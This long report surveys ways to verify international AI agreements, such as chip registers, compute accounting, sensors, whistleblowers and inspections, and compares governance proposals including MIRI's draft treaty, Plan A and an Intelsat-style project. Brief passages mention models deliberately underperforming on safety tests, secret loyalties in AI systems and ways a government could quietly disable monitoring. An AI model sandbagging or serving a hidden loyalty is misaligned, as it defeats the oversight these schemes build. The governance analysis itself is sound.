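Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a way of tracking chips that needs no new technology. Each country declares its AI data centres and keeps a register of who owns every AI chip and where it is. Inspectors visit the data centres, compare a random sample of chips with the register, and install cameras to detect any chips being removed. New chips are registered at the factory, which is manageable because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones. Existing chips are harder to trace because there are millions of them and nobody has tracked them centrally.

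Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a fairly small sample. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips but has moved 200 of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 150 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%.

Scher and Thiergart estimate that a country could set up the register and the inspections in less than a year, and joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre in less than two, counting from when governments begin the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates inspection as "currently deployable", but points out that it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

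Chips could also help prove where they are. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. This works only if nobody can copy the secret key that identifies the chip. Scher and Thiergart expect the method to take two to four years to develop.

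Inspectors need more than a chip's location to tell what it is doing. They could use compute accounting, which compares the work a data centre could have done with the work its operator can prove it did. For example, 10,000 chips running for 90 days provide 21.6 million chip-hours. If inspectors confirm that permitted jobs used 20 million, 1.6 million are unexplained, which is too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. But four such data centres would have 6.4 million unexplained chip-hours between them, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several sites. Inspectors would therefore have to add up the unexplained chip-hours for the whole country.

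Inspectors could confirm a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals during training, along with the data and settings. Inspectors pick a few intervals at random, start from the saved copy at the beginning of each, and repeat the training on a computer that both sides trust. If the result closely matches the next saved copy, the record is probably genuine. This takes much less computation than repeating the whole run, but Scher and Thiergart think the method needs another one to five years of development. Rival governments don't yet have a computer that they both trust, and researchers are still working on tests for forged records. The amount of computation also varies in normal practice, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations on paper might actually use one and a half times as many.

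A cruder method is to restrict the connections between chips. An operator might divide a data centre into groups of 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones between groups. People could still use finished text models, which need little communication between groups, but conventional large-scale training would become impractical. Inspectors could check the cables without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart think this method could be ready in under a year, but warn that new training methods may make it ineffective. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, is more pessimistic and argues that current prototypes for proving that a data centre runs only finished models would probably not work.

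### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the possible methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle confirm all four claims by itself, so a second layer backs up the first.

| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is | Who might quietly disable it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code, data and models a chip uses | Partial versions exist; strong ones may take 3–5 years | The chip's designer or maker, or a government that can put pressure on them |
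| Network taps | Data moving between chips or in and out of a data centre | Early designs; secure devices may take 2–5 years | The data centre's operator or the device's supplier |
| Physical sensors | Power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals | Laboratory tests; simple uses may take up to 2 years | The data centre's operator or the sensor's supplier |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know and choose to report | Under a year | An employer or government that can frighten staff |
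| Interviews | What staff reveal when questioned | Under a year | A government that can choose or threaten the people interviewed |
| National intelligence | Whatever another state can discover | In use now | The leader of the state that does the spying, by withholding the results |

The timings come from Scher and Thiergart, who call them rough.

The first layer uses each AI chip to record its own work, which gives inspectors a more direct view than any other layer. A feature called secure boot allows the chip to start only with approved software. That software logs each job, and the chip signs the log with its secret key, so inspectors can later see which code and data produced a particular model.

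Manufacturers design AI chips mainly for speed. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's relevant technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Rival governments would also have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips, chiefly Nvidia and TSMC.

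A separate device that monitors the chip is easier to secure than the chip itself. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, and a trusted computer checks whether the sample fits the job the operator has declared. Operators could add taps to existing data centres, but a tap that captured all the traffic would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the links between the data centre and the outside world instead. There are far fewer of these, but a device there would not record traffic that stays inside the data centre. The paper's design is still only an outline.

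Sensors provide less detail but expose fewer secrets. Inspectors could read the code once while a chip runs an approved job, record the pattern of the chip's power use, and afterwards check only that the pattern stays the same. They would need to read the code again whenever the operator changed the job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports measurements of the current supplied to an Nvidia H200 NVL chip. This is useful progress, but monitoring a huge data centre whose operator may be trying to deceive the inspectors is much harder than a laboratory test. Precise monitoring might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

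Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a field that is now developing components and pilot projects. The company has a commercial interest, since it supplied the sensing hardware for the H200 measurements, but its description fits the other evidence. *If you can't trust then verify* presents a draft scheme by the researcher Cankaya for rivals to check what happens in each other's data centres, and he stresses that many parts still need extensive work. No two rival governments are known to have tried such devices on each other.

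According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Work done in 2026 is consistent with that estimate but doesn't show that governments have begun the effort. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two countries could start before they agree on any limit, because testing a sensor together commits neither to slowing down.

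### People who know about a breach

Methods that rely on people are much closer to being ready. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see some of what their employer has declared, so that they can recognise false statements. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly, which would make it harder for an employer to keep a potential whistleblower away from inspectors. Employees could report breaches of the agreement but not other secrets. Scher and Thiergart would add guarantees of asylum, since a person who reports a powerful government may not be safe at home.

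Inspectors could ask many employees the same narrow questions and look for inconsistent answers. Scher and Thiergart want these interviews to come with safety guarantees. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

Both methods weaken as AI replaces staff. The papers on these models list 287 contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Gemini, but later projects may need fewer. Construction and maintenance workers may remain, though they might not know what the chips are doing.

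A country can use its own intelligence services to monitor the other side without permission. Satellites can find large construction sites, although they struggle to tell AI data centres from other data centres, and spies or intercepted messages may reveal what happens inside. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. That is reasonable while the two are rivals, but if their leaders agreed to overlook each other's breaches, the country relying on them might not find out.

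AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes stationing inspectors inside AI companies. They would work alongside the staff, question them, examine the hardware and use AI agents to search company files. This "Whole-Lab Inspection" would not require years of research. Scher and Thiergart also make the point that inspectors with more access can manage with less advanced technology, and this proposal is a strong version of it.

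Commenters on *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* object that governments would not open classified sites and that their security agencies would resist giving up a strategic advantage. This is especially serious where power is concentrated, because a leader who wanted to misuse AI would probably put the work in a classified project. Inspecting unclassified sites would still make it harder to divert their chips and staff to a secret one.

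Even supporters of ambitious agreements are unsure how well inspectors could find secret projects. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, by Lifland and five colleagues, recommends an international deal to make all AI research public and have several countries develop AI slowly together. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team admits "substantial uncertainty" in its analysis of covert projects.

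### Safety tests and deployed systems

Inspectors could confirm that the model people use is the one that passed its safety test without seeing the model itself. A secure chip would take a digital fingerprint of the model during the test and another while it is in use, and inspectors would compare the two. Scher and Thiergart say the principle is largely settled, but they expect it will take one to four years to develop a version that is secure enough. Matching fingerprints show only that the model is the same. The test may have missed a dangerous ability, or the developer may have deliberately made the model perform badly on it.

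If an agreement restricts how a finished model is used, inspectors have to know where every copy is running and confirm that each has the required safeguards. Scher and Thiergart consider the most promising approach to be keeping the model in a few closely monitored data centres with security strong enough to stop even the developer from taking a copy out. They estimate that this would take one to five years.

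### How several methods add up

Suppose four independent methods could each detect the same breach, with invented probabilities of 0.3 for a check of chip records, 0.3 for network taps, 0.4 for a whistleblower programme and 0.5 for foreign intelligence. The probability that all four miss the breach is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.147, so the probability that at least one detects it is about 0.85.

If one government runs the agency that keeps the records, controls the company that maintains the taps, and can threaten the staff, it can disable the first three methods. Only foreign intelligence remains, and the chance of detection falls to 0.5. In the compliance model, a party that would gain 24 from cheating and lose 40 if caught complies only when the chance of detection is above 0.6, so foreign intelligence alone would not deter it, though all four methods together would.

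Adding methods doesn't necessarily solve the problem. A fifth method with a 0.5 chance of detection would raise the total chance from 0.85 to 0.93. But if the same government could switch that method off too, the chance of detecting a violation by that government would remain at 0.5. A weaker method with a 0.3 chance, run by someone outside that government's control, would raise it to 0.65. Designers should therefore choose methods that depend on different people, states and suppliers, even if some are weaker.

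Weaknesses shared by several verification methods are often hard to see. For example, one public arrest could stop people from speaking in interviews and from using whistleblower programmes. Two brands of sensor may contain the same company's chip. If inspectors use one AI system to analyse everything they collect, a secret loyalty in that system could undermine all the methods.

An agreement between the United States and China could apply this rule fairly simply. Inspectors from other countries could check the chip registers, and engineers from both sides could build the sensors together and take random samples apart. A whistleblower office could be based in a country that neither government controls. Each side would also continue to spy on the other. A president who wanted to hide a breach would then have to corrupt foreign inspectors, defeat the jointly built sensors, silence staff and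 deceive a rival's intelligence service.

Others should also be able to notice when a method stops working. If a government expels inspectors, everyone knows. Baker and colleagues note that states can treat such a refusal as evidence of a violation, and an agreement could make it a breach in itself. A method that keeps producing reassuring reports after someone has tampered with it is more dangerous. Sensors should therefore send regular signals to more than one country, with a short deadline for explaining any gap.

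Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each of four independent methods wrongly reports a breach 5% of the time in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is about 19%. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to unclear evidence in steps: ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand closer monitoring, and only then require a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty. This avoids ending an agreement over a faulty sensor, but it also gives a party that is cheating time to finish. The steps therefore need deadlines much shorter than the time a forbidden training run would take.

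### Inspection and secrecy

An inspector who can prove that a company is following the rules may also be able to steal its model. Model weights, training methods and customers' data are extremely valuable, and a military project has further secrets. Some governments would refuse inspections because they honestly wanted to protect these secrets, but a leader with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was true.

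Many proposals let inspectors ask a question and receive only a short answer. The company would put its model into a sealed computing environment, and the inspectors would add their tests. Both would approve the program beforehand, and it would output only "pass" or "fail". Existing chips can do a limited version of this, which Britain's AI Security Institute has used in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But a state might be able to break into today's chips, so neither side could fully rely on the environment to stay sealed.

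Another solution is a small data centre that both sides guard. The inspecting country supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust that the results are genuine. The inspected country controls the building, blocks outside communication and searches everyone who leaves, to keep its secrets inside. This relies more on walls and guards than on unproven chips. A bribed guard could still defeat it, though a country already runs that risk in its own data centres.

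AI inspectors could read secret code, report a conclusion and then have their memory wiped, which is impossible with a person. Scher and Thiergart think such systems might be available in one to four years. Both governments would first have to agree on a model that neither had secretly influenced. Human inspectors may be the better choice for the most important questions, even though they might remember secrets, because a secret loyalty in a model is so hard to find.

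Governments can also reduce the number of secrets an inspector might see. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI data centres away from military bases and from other kinds of computing. *AI 2040* goes much further by making AI research public, which would leave companies with fewer technical secrets and make it harder for one of them to get far ahead. Publishing the research would also give dangerous methods to anyone with enough chips, so this approach depends on the agreement controlling chips well.

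### Limits on the inspectors' power

A body that can inspect every large data centre would know where each country's compute is, what its companies are building and which sites an attacker should hit first. A government with its own copy of the chip register could also see which companies and universities can develop advanced AI without its help. This information would help anyone trying to concentrate power.

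The danger is greater if the equipment can stop chips as well as observe them. Under one proposal, chips would need a regularly renewed digital licence and would slow down or stop without it. This would make hidden data centres much less useful. But whoever issued the licences could shut down a rival's hospitals and power grid if those relied on the same chips. They could also keep renewing the licences of an ally that was breaking the rules.

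Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown. Alternatively, each country could issue its own licences while inspectors see how many it issues. Inspectors could then notice an unexplained cluster of chips but could not turn it off. The IAEA similarly reports violations and leaves punishment to governments. But under this arrangement, a powerful country may block any action. Requiring several approvals also offers little protection if one government can pressure most of the people who give them. The membership and voting rules of the inspecting body therefore matter as much as its equipment.

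Designers could also limit inspections to very large data centres, which would protect small companies, universities and home users from unnecessary monitoring. But each time better algorithms forced the size threshold down, inspectors would gain access to more of the economy.

Verification can encourage concentration in another way. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors' work is easier when a few countries keep their AI chips in a few places. They argue that many people could still use those chips over the internet, as cloud customers do now, but this is true only while the host government allows it. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models showed how quickly a government can cut off foreign users, and a government could do the same to most of its own citizens. An agreement that gathers chips to make them easier to count should therefore keep them under several owners and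 in more than one country.

The deal proposed in *AI 2040* relies partly on a threat. Participating countries would accept "mutually assured compute destruction", so a country that abandoned the deal could lose the computers it needed to benefit from doing so. This might work against a leader who could expel inspectors, because the threat does not depend on that leader's cooperation. But it would also make data centres military targets, and a false alarm could lead to an attack on a country that had kept its promises.

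### What a clean inspection report can hide

Suppose two governments agree not to train models above a certain size and to test every frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. One of them keeps both promises but uses its approved models to read its citizens' messages, identify people who might organise protests and send police drones to their homes. Its chip register is accurate and its safety tests are genuine, so the inspectors report full compliance.

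Better sensors would not change that report, because the agreement doesn't forbid what the government is doing. The activity might also use too few chips to count as large. Baker and colleagues think that staff reports and physical sensors are unlikely to detect small deployments reliably. Chip security features and network taps might, but they are among the least mature methods.

States could write broader rules. Baker and colleagues include respect for individual rights among the standards that an agreement might set for widely used models. Scher and Thiergart discuss agreements on how models must behave, such as a rule that no model will carry out a military first strike. Inspectors could repeat part of a model's training to check that its developer had included the rule, but they could not be sure that the model would always follow it. Scher and Thiergart tentatively estimate that solving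 this problem would take between one and a hundred years.

It would be easier to check who can give orders to an AI system. Each government could declare how many officials must approve the use of AI by its army and police, and inspectors could test whether the systems refuse orders from a single person. But governments have little incentive to propose this, since any country that asked about another's police would have to answer questions about its own. Leaders who want to rule alone would have the strongest reason to refuse such inspections.

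Protecting state secrets widens the gap. A whistleblower office that accepts only reports of treaty violations would have to turn away a police officer who reported that the force's AI now obeyed only the president.

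## How to distribute control and benefits

Limiting frontier AI to one or two projects would make it easier to inspect and leave developers with few rivals to race, but it would concentrate power. With fifty projects, none could easily dominate the rest, but any of them might skip safety work to keep up or release something dangerous. Designers of an agreement can reduce this tradeoff through rules on who votes, who can use the systems and who receives the profits, but no proposal so far has eliminated it.

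### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if Western countries merged their AGI development. Western companies would stop racing each other, although teams inside the merged project might still compete. They would also lose a commercial reason to look for flaws in each other's models. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooled chips could give the United States a longer lead and so more time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own projects. Politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to stop development at a dangerous moment.

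Security could improve or get worse. A merged project would probably have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies would try harder to break in and might start sooner.

It is easier to predict that a single project would concentrate power. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose a secret loyalty. No Western competitor would push the project to sell its best model, so the public would probably have access only to weaker AI. Because a country has only one president, the government would become more closely entangled with a single project than it could with five companies.

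To reduce these dangers, the project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and a law could stop it from lobbying or investing in the media. But the leaders of a single project could change its rules once they were powerful enough, whereas a company with competitors sells access because its customers would otherwise leave. Forethought is very uncertain, but its best guess is that merging projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

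Several companies offer less protection if they all answer to the same government, so it also matters which countries the projects are in.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes the most centralised arrangement, in which one international facility would have a monopoly on AGI development and a moratorium would stop everyone else. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests how such a facility might guard against its own staff. A risk-monitoring team would be separate from the people managing the risks, and another division would prepare plans for emergencies, including an internal power grab. These precautions are sensible, but the project's head could dissolve both teams unless someone outside the project had the power to prevent it.

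### Four proposals compared

Other proposals spread control more widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in November 2025, would put the United States and China in charge of a worldwide halt. In *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), the AI Futures Project recommends slow, public development by many companies. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a jointly owned project modelled on Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global communications satellite system. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want "middle powers", countries with large markets but little frontier AI, to allow only AI that meets safety requirements into their markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

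| Proposal | Members | Voting | Access to AI | Division of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | The United States and China govern; other states can join | Both must agree, and each has a veto | Existing models stay in use; large new training runs stop | No formula; only members may own large numbers of AI chips |
| Plan A | The United States, China and others | No fixed rule | Public research; dozens of companies reach the frontier | Fees for chips and robots pay for a dividend |
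| "Intelsat for AGI" | The United States and eight allies; others can buy shares | By ownership, with 52% for the United States | Restricted paid access for countries that follow the rules | By ownership, with 10% reserved for countries that follow the rules |
| Market access | Countries such as India, Japan and Brazil, and EU states | No rule proposed | Companies must pass tests to sell to members' customers | No formula |

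### A council of two

MIRI's draft agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would set policy, adopt the budget and appoint the head of a technical body for a four-year term. The council could dismiss the head at any time. In an emergency, the head could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both governments approved it.

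The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. A French company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would therefore need permission from Washington and Beijing, though the technical body could grant exemptions for safe uses such as medical technology. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in total in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries that stayed out could not legally get such chips from members.

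A council this small could act quickly, and MIRI argues that it reflects who has the power. The draft's notes compare it to the board of the IAEA, but that board has 35 members. Thirteen have seats because of their nuclear capability, and the other 22 are elected to two-year terms, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). Under MIRI's draft, other countries could take part in the council's debates only if the two governments invited them.

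The council's decisions require consensus, so neither government could use it to give the other orders, and either could block a decision that threatened it. The council also approves challenge inspections, which investigate suspected cheating. If the consensus rule covered these approvals, an accused member could block its own inspection. The draft partly compensates by having each of the two countries run its own checks on the other.

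The two governments could also collude. They might quietly exempt their own military laboratories while still denying chips to everyone else, and no other country could vote against it. Adding even two or three members with reason to distrust both governments would make collusion harder.

MIRI acknowledges that governments could abuse records of who does AI research and central control of chips, but replies that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. This is a good answer if superintelligence is close. If it is decades away, governments would have the new powers long before citizens saw much benefit from them. The draft also postpones part of the problem, because one possible condition for ending the halt is a globally monitored project to develop AI. Somebody would have to govern that project, and the two council members would be in the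 best position to claim that role.

### Many companies and destructible data centres

In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and make all AI research public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. AI development is slow, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The plan includes a mutual threat to destroy data centres, but unlike in the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed, governments would deliberately make their own computers vulnerable.

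The plan has no voting rule. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for models to keep learning while people use them. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators are alarmed, and the dispute reaches the two presidents, who threaten and shout at each other until they agree on a ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a forum post, objects that treaties are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining. Governments might refuse to put their economies at a rival's mercy unless they first know how they would settle smaller disputes.

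One of the plan's writers at the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better structure. He added that public research and mutual vulnerability would be an improvement even if governments had to handle each case as it arose. That may be true once a deal exists, but a cautious government would still need to be persuaded to sign it.

The critic also doubts that the threat of destruction would deter both sides from cheating. Radar can detect a missile launch, but no comparable signal shows that AI has become too dangerous, so each side would have to rely on experts who disagree. The Chinese and American economies might also depend on AI to different degrees. If China needed its data centres less, it could gain by starting an exchange of attacks that destroyed both countries' computers.

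A dominant party could capture Plan A by keeping its monitoring and dropping its protections. Because the plan bans further advanced open-weight models, most people would use AI on computers that governments could watch. According to the critic, the plan allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for services that store no conversations and 100 billion for services without that protection. At those limits, only about a millionth of capacity would offer the strongest privacy. The plan's writer told the critic that governments could also make the alternatives to the plan more authoritarian, and that the plan would still work if it allowed more private use and dropped the ban on open-weight models. Making both changes before anyone signed would be safer. A commenter doubts that governments would accept such protections, arguing that whoever carries out a plan of this kind would always benefit from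 a version that gave them more power.

*AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that governments would control growth by auctioning permits for chips and robots, and would spend much of the money on a citizen's dividend. Webull's *New Think Tank Forecast Sparks Jim Chanos' SpaceX Jab* reports payments to American adults of $45,000 each in 2032 and $1 million by 2035. These amounts depend on extraordinary economic growth. A reader's comment on *Job less utopia macroeconomics in the age of AGI* notes that people outside the United States would get less because the writers thought this was more plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* points out that America makes only good choices in the scenario. The scenario is therefore a poor test of what would happen under a president who wanted to misuse the system.

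### Owning a project together

Intelsat is the best historical example of a leading country sharing control of a technology it could have developed alone. The United States had a substantial lead in communications satellites in the early 1960s but wanted to win friends in the Cold War and prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly. In 1964 it founded Intelsat with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Its first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered the world by 1969.

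Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains how Intelsat's members divided power. Each member's share of the votes depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1%. New members could receive no more than 17% in total, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%. But fourteen kinds of important decision needed 12.5% of the votes on top of the American share, so the Americans had to persuade some Europeans. On a few subjects, such as budgets and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia had exactly 8.5% between them, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

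Intelsat's members paid for its satellite system in return for service, a share of the profits and free access to its inventions and technical data. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system at first. The founders promised to renegotiate, and the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%. Intelsat later faced competition from regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

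Forethought proposes an AGI project founded by the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that kept the rules, and later members, including China if it wished to join, could buy the remaining 23%. Companies could also buy shares but would have no votes. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and members would not train models using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's permission.

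Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Choosing the AI's basic instructions, deploying a model or releasing its weights would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought also wants those instructions to prevent loyalty to any one country or person.

The two-thirds rule could let the United States make even major decisions alone, depending on how members count the votes. If companies bought all 23% of the shares on sale and members left non-voting shares out of the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. Forethought's main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The treaty text in its appendix omits that condition. Anyone who adapts the text should restore it and state which shares count towards the total.

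The United States could also ignore the votes and seize the data centres once it had AGI. To prevent that, the plan would put half of the computing power in other founding countries, give every founder access to switches that shut down the data centres, and split the encrypted model so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock it. Forethought does not assume that this kind of encryption is technically feasible. The protection would fail if American staff had copied the model while it was unlocked, or if the switches depended on equipment the United States controlled.

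The wait before renegotiation may be a bigger danger than any voting rule. In 1964 everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so a promise to renegotiate was worth having. Forethought proposes replacing its interim agreement within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. If the project had given the United States a decisive advantage by then, the other members would have little left to bargain with.

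America's allies have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites, because the United States relies on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and on Taiwan for chips. Both could refuse to supply a purely American project. But AI has more important military uses, so the United States would be less willing to share its technology. A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* commented that a project with many members might be unable to stop its methods from spreading. Forethought describes its design as a work in progress and says many of the details are surely wrong, but the design is still the most specific of the four about who decides what.

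### Market access for safer AI

Countries that host no frontier project can still decide what companies may sell to their citizens. LaForge and Orr suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa, EU members and others should make access to their combined markets depend on pre-deployment safety tests and independent audits. These countries could also share test laboratories and a system for reporting incidents. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency. A summit in Geneva in June 2027 would be a chance to agree on a common position.

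These countries would have more influence together than alone. A company that earned, for example, 40% of its revenue from them would probably accept several months of tests, but it might leave a small country's market if only that country demanded them. Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a diplomatic forum on AI safety, also wants middle powers to pool their computers and experts, as he writes in The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. That would help them judge a company's evidence for themselves.

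The United States could break up the group by offering one member better terms on chips or threatening another with tariffs. A large member could also divide it from within. The EU, for example, might insist on tests that suit European companies. The group should therefore agree in advance on who can exclude a model and whether a member may make an exception for its own market. As with the EU's AI Act, the threat of exclusion has no effect on a model that a company does not plan to sell.

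### What a vote is worth

Middle powers might also ask for seats on an international body that controlled frontier AI. The Korea Times puts the rough shares of world compute at 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 5% for the EU, which leaves 5% for all other countries. Suppose the body had 100 votes divided in these proportions and, for simplicity, that the other countries always voted together.

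The Banzhaf index measures how often a member's vote is decisive, meaning that a winning combination of members would lose if that member left. Each member's voting power is the number of combinations in which its vote is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. No combination without the United States has more than 25 votes, which is too few to win, so only the eight combinations that include it matter here.

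| Who votes yes | Total | Decisive if 50 votes are needed | Decisive if 80 are needed | Decisive if 90 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 75 | US | Loses | Loses |
| US, China | 90 | US | US, China | US, China |
| US, EU | 80 | US | US, EU | Loses |
| US, others | 80 | US | US, others | Loses |
| US, China, EU | 95 | US | US | US, China |
| US, China, others | 95 | US | US | US, China |
| US, EU, others | 85 | US | US | Loses |
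| All four | 100 | US | US | US, China |

If a decision needs 50 votes, the United States is decisive eight times and nobody else is, so it has 100% of the power. If a decision needs 80, the United States is decisive seven times and each of the others once, ten times in total, so the United States has 70% of the power and the others have 10% each. China gains nothing from having three times as many votes as the EU, because the United States can reach 80 with any one partner. If a decision needs 90, the United States and China are each decisive four times and have 50% of the power each. The EU and the other countries then have none, and the result is the same as in MIRI's council of two.

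A requirement of 96 or more votes would make every member's consent necessary, so each would have 25% of the power. Small members would be powerful, but any of them could also stop the body from acting.

All of these rules let the United States block any decision, including an inspection of its own data centres. If a country under suspicion could not vote on its own case, the remaining members would have 25 votes. China's 15 would be a majority, so China could order inspections of American sites alone. Requiring two-thirds of the remaining votes would force China to win over either the EU or the other countries.

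Formal voting power also leaves out leverage. If a decision required 80 votes, the United States would need only one partner, perhaps an ally that depended on American chips. The index also treats every combination as equally likely, although some partners would be much easier for the United States to persuade.

Voting weights shouldn't change every year with countries' compute, because governments could then gain votes by buying chips, which would give them another reason to race. Forethought makes a similar argument against basing votes on population, since advanced AI might let a country add digital citizens very quickly. It prefers fixed weights, but admits they could become badly out of proportion over time.

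### Sharing money, access and models

Countries that receive nothing from a leading AI project have more reason to steal from it or attack it, as the compliance model suggests. Sharing the gains can reduce that temptation. Forethought argues that the gains also need to reach different groups inside each member country, so that one government or agency does not overwhelm everyone else. Yelizarova's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend if AI breaks the link between work and income.

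The payments depend heavily on how large the AI economy becomes. "Intelsat for AGI" would divide half of the 10% reserve equally among countries and half by population. If the project made $1 trillion a year in profit and eligible countries had six billion people, the reserve would pay an average of about $17 per person a year. Profits would have to be much larger to replace anyone's wages.

The main objection to benefit sharing is that it can increase dependence. A government that relied on an annual payment would hesitate to accuse the payer of breaking the agreement, and its citizens would have lost the bargaining power that came from their work. Shares with voting rights are better than gifts because owners can demand records and help choose managers. Payments should also start early, with some of the money in funds that the leading country cannot seize. Those protections rely on courts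 and other governments, so they would be much weaker against someone with a decisive advantage.

Access to AI can also balance power within a government. Under structured access, a legislature, its auditors and the courts could use models as capable as the president's without receiving copies. Suppose the president's lawyers used the newest model to find a legal argument for postponing an election, while judges had a week to examine the argument with a model two years older. The judges might miss a flaw that the newer model would have found. The AI Futures Project recommends limiting the gap between the models that company staff and the public can use, and governments could similarly limit the gap between the models their branches can use.

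Security officials would object that each additional user could leak secrets. Logs and limits on dangerous uses can reduce that risk while the model itself stays in a protected data centre. A harder problem is that the executive might switch off the other branches' access or alter the model they use. A law could give each branch its own contract and budget, and at least one branch should use a different supplier. Staff would also need enough training to question the model's answers. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) identifies education, infrastructure and possible misuse as major obstacles for an institution that would share AI between countries. A poorly equipped court could have the same difficulty.

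Open-weight release gives people the most independence, because nobody can later cut off a model they have already downloaded. The main objection is that the developer can't take the model back either, even if users remove the safeguards and find that it can help make a biological weapon. Researchers at MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that had used more training than the limit in their draft agreement. Many were already public, so the draft would try only to prevent large modifications to them.

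Developers could reduce the danger by releasing models only after outsiders had tested them and defenders had had time to prepare. Even with a year's delay, universities and smaller countries could still build on recent technology. But people who wanted to seize power would have had the model during that year, and they would have far more chips to run it on. Open-weight release is therefore more useful for preventing permanent dependence on a few suppliers than for closing a short, dangerous lead. Where a model could help someone cause mass deaths, structured access is better.

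### The choices for a designer

The number of projects allowed should depend partly on how well inspectors can monitor them. Reliable inspection makes it safer to have several projects in different countries, which can expose one another's abuses. If inspectors are likely to miss a dangerous project, the case for allowing only a few is stronger, but their owners then need outside checks before the projects become powerful.

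A halt like the one MIRI proposes would, while it lasted, keep any small group from controlling superintelligence and give governments time to work out how to share control. Continued development would bring medical and economic benefits sooner, and governments might accept it more readily, but the rules for sharing control would have to work from the start. The designers of an agreement have more reason to choose the halt if they think safety problems will take many years to solve.

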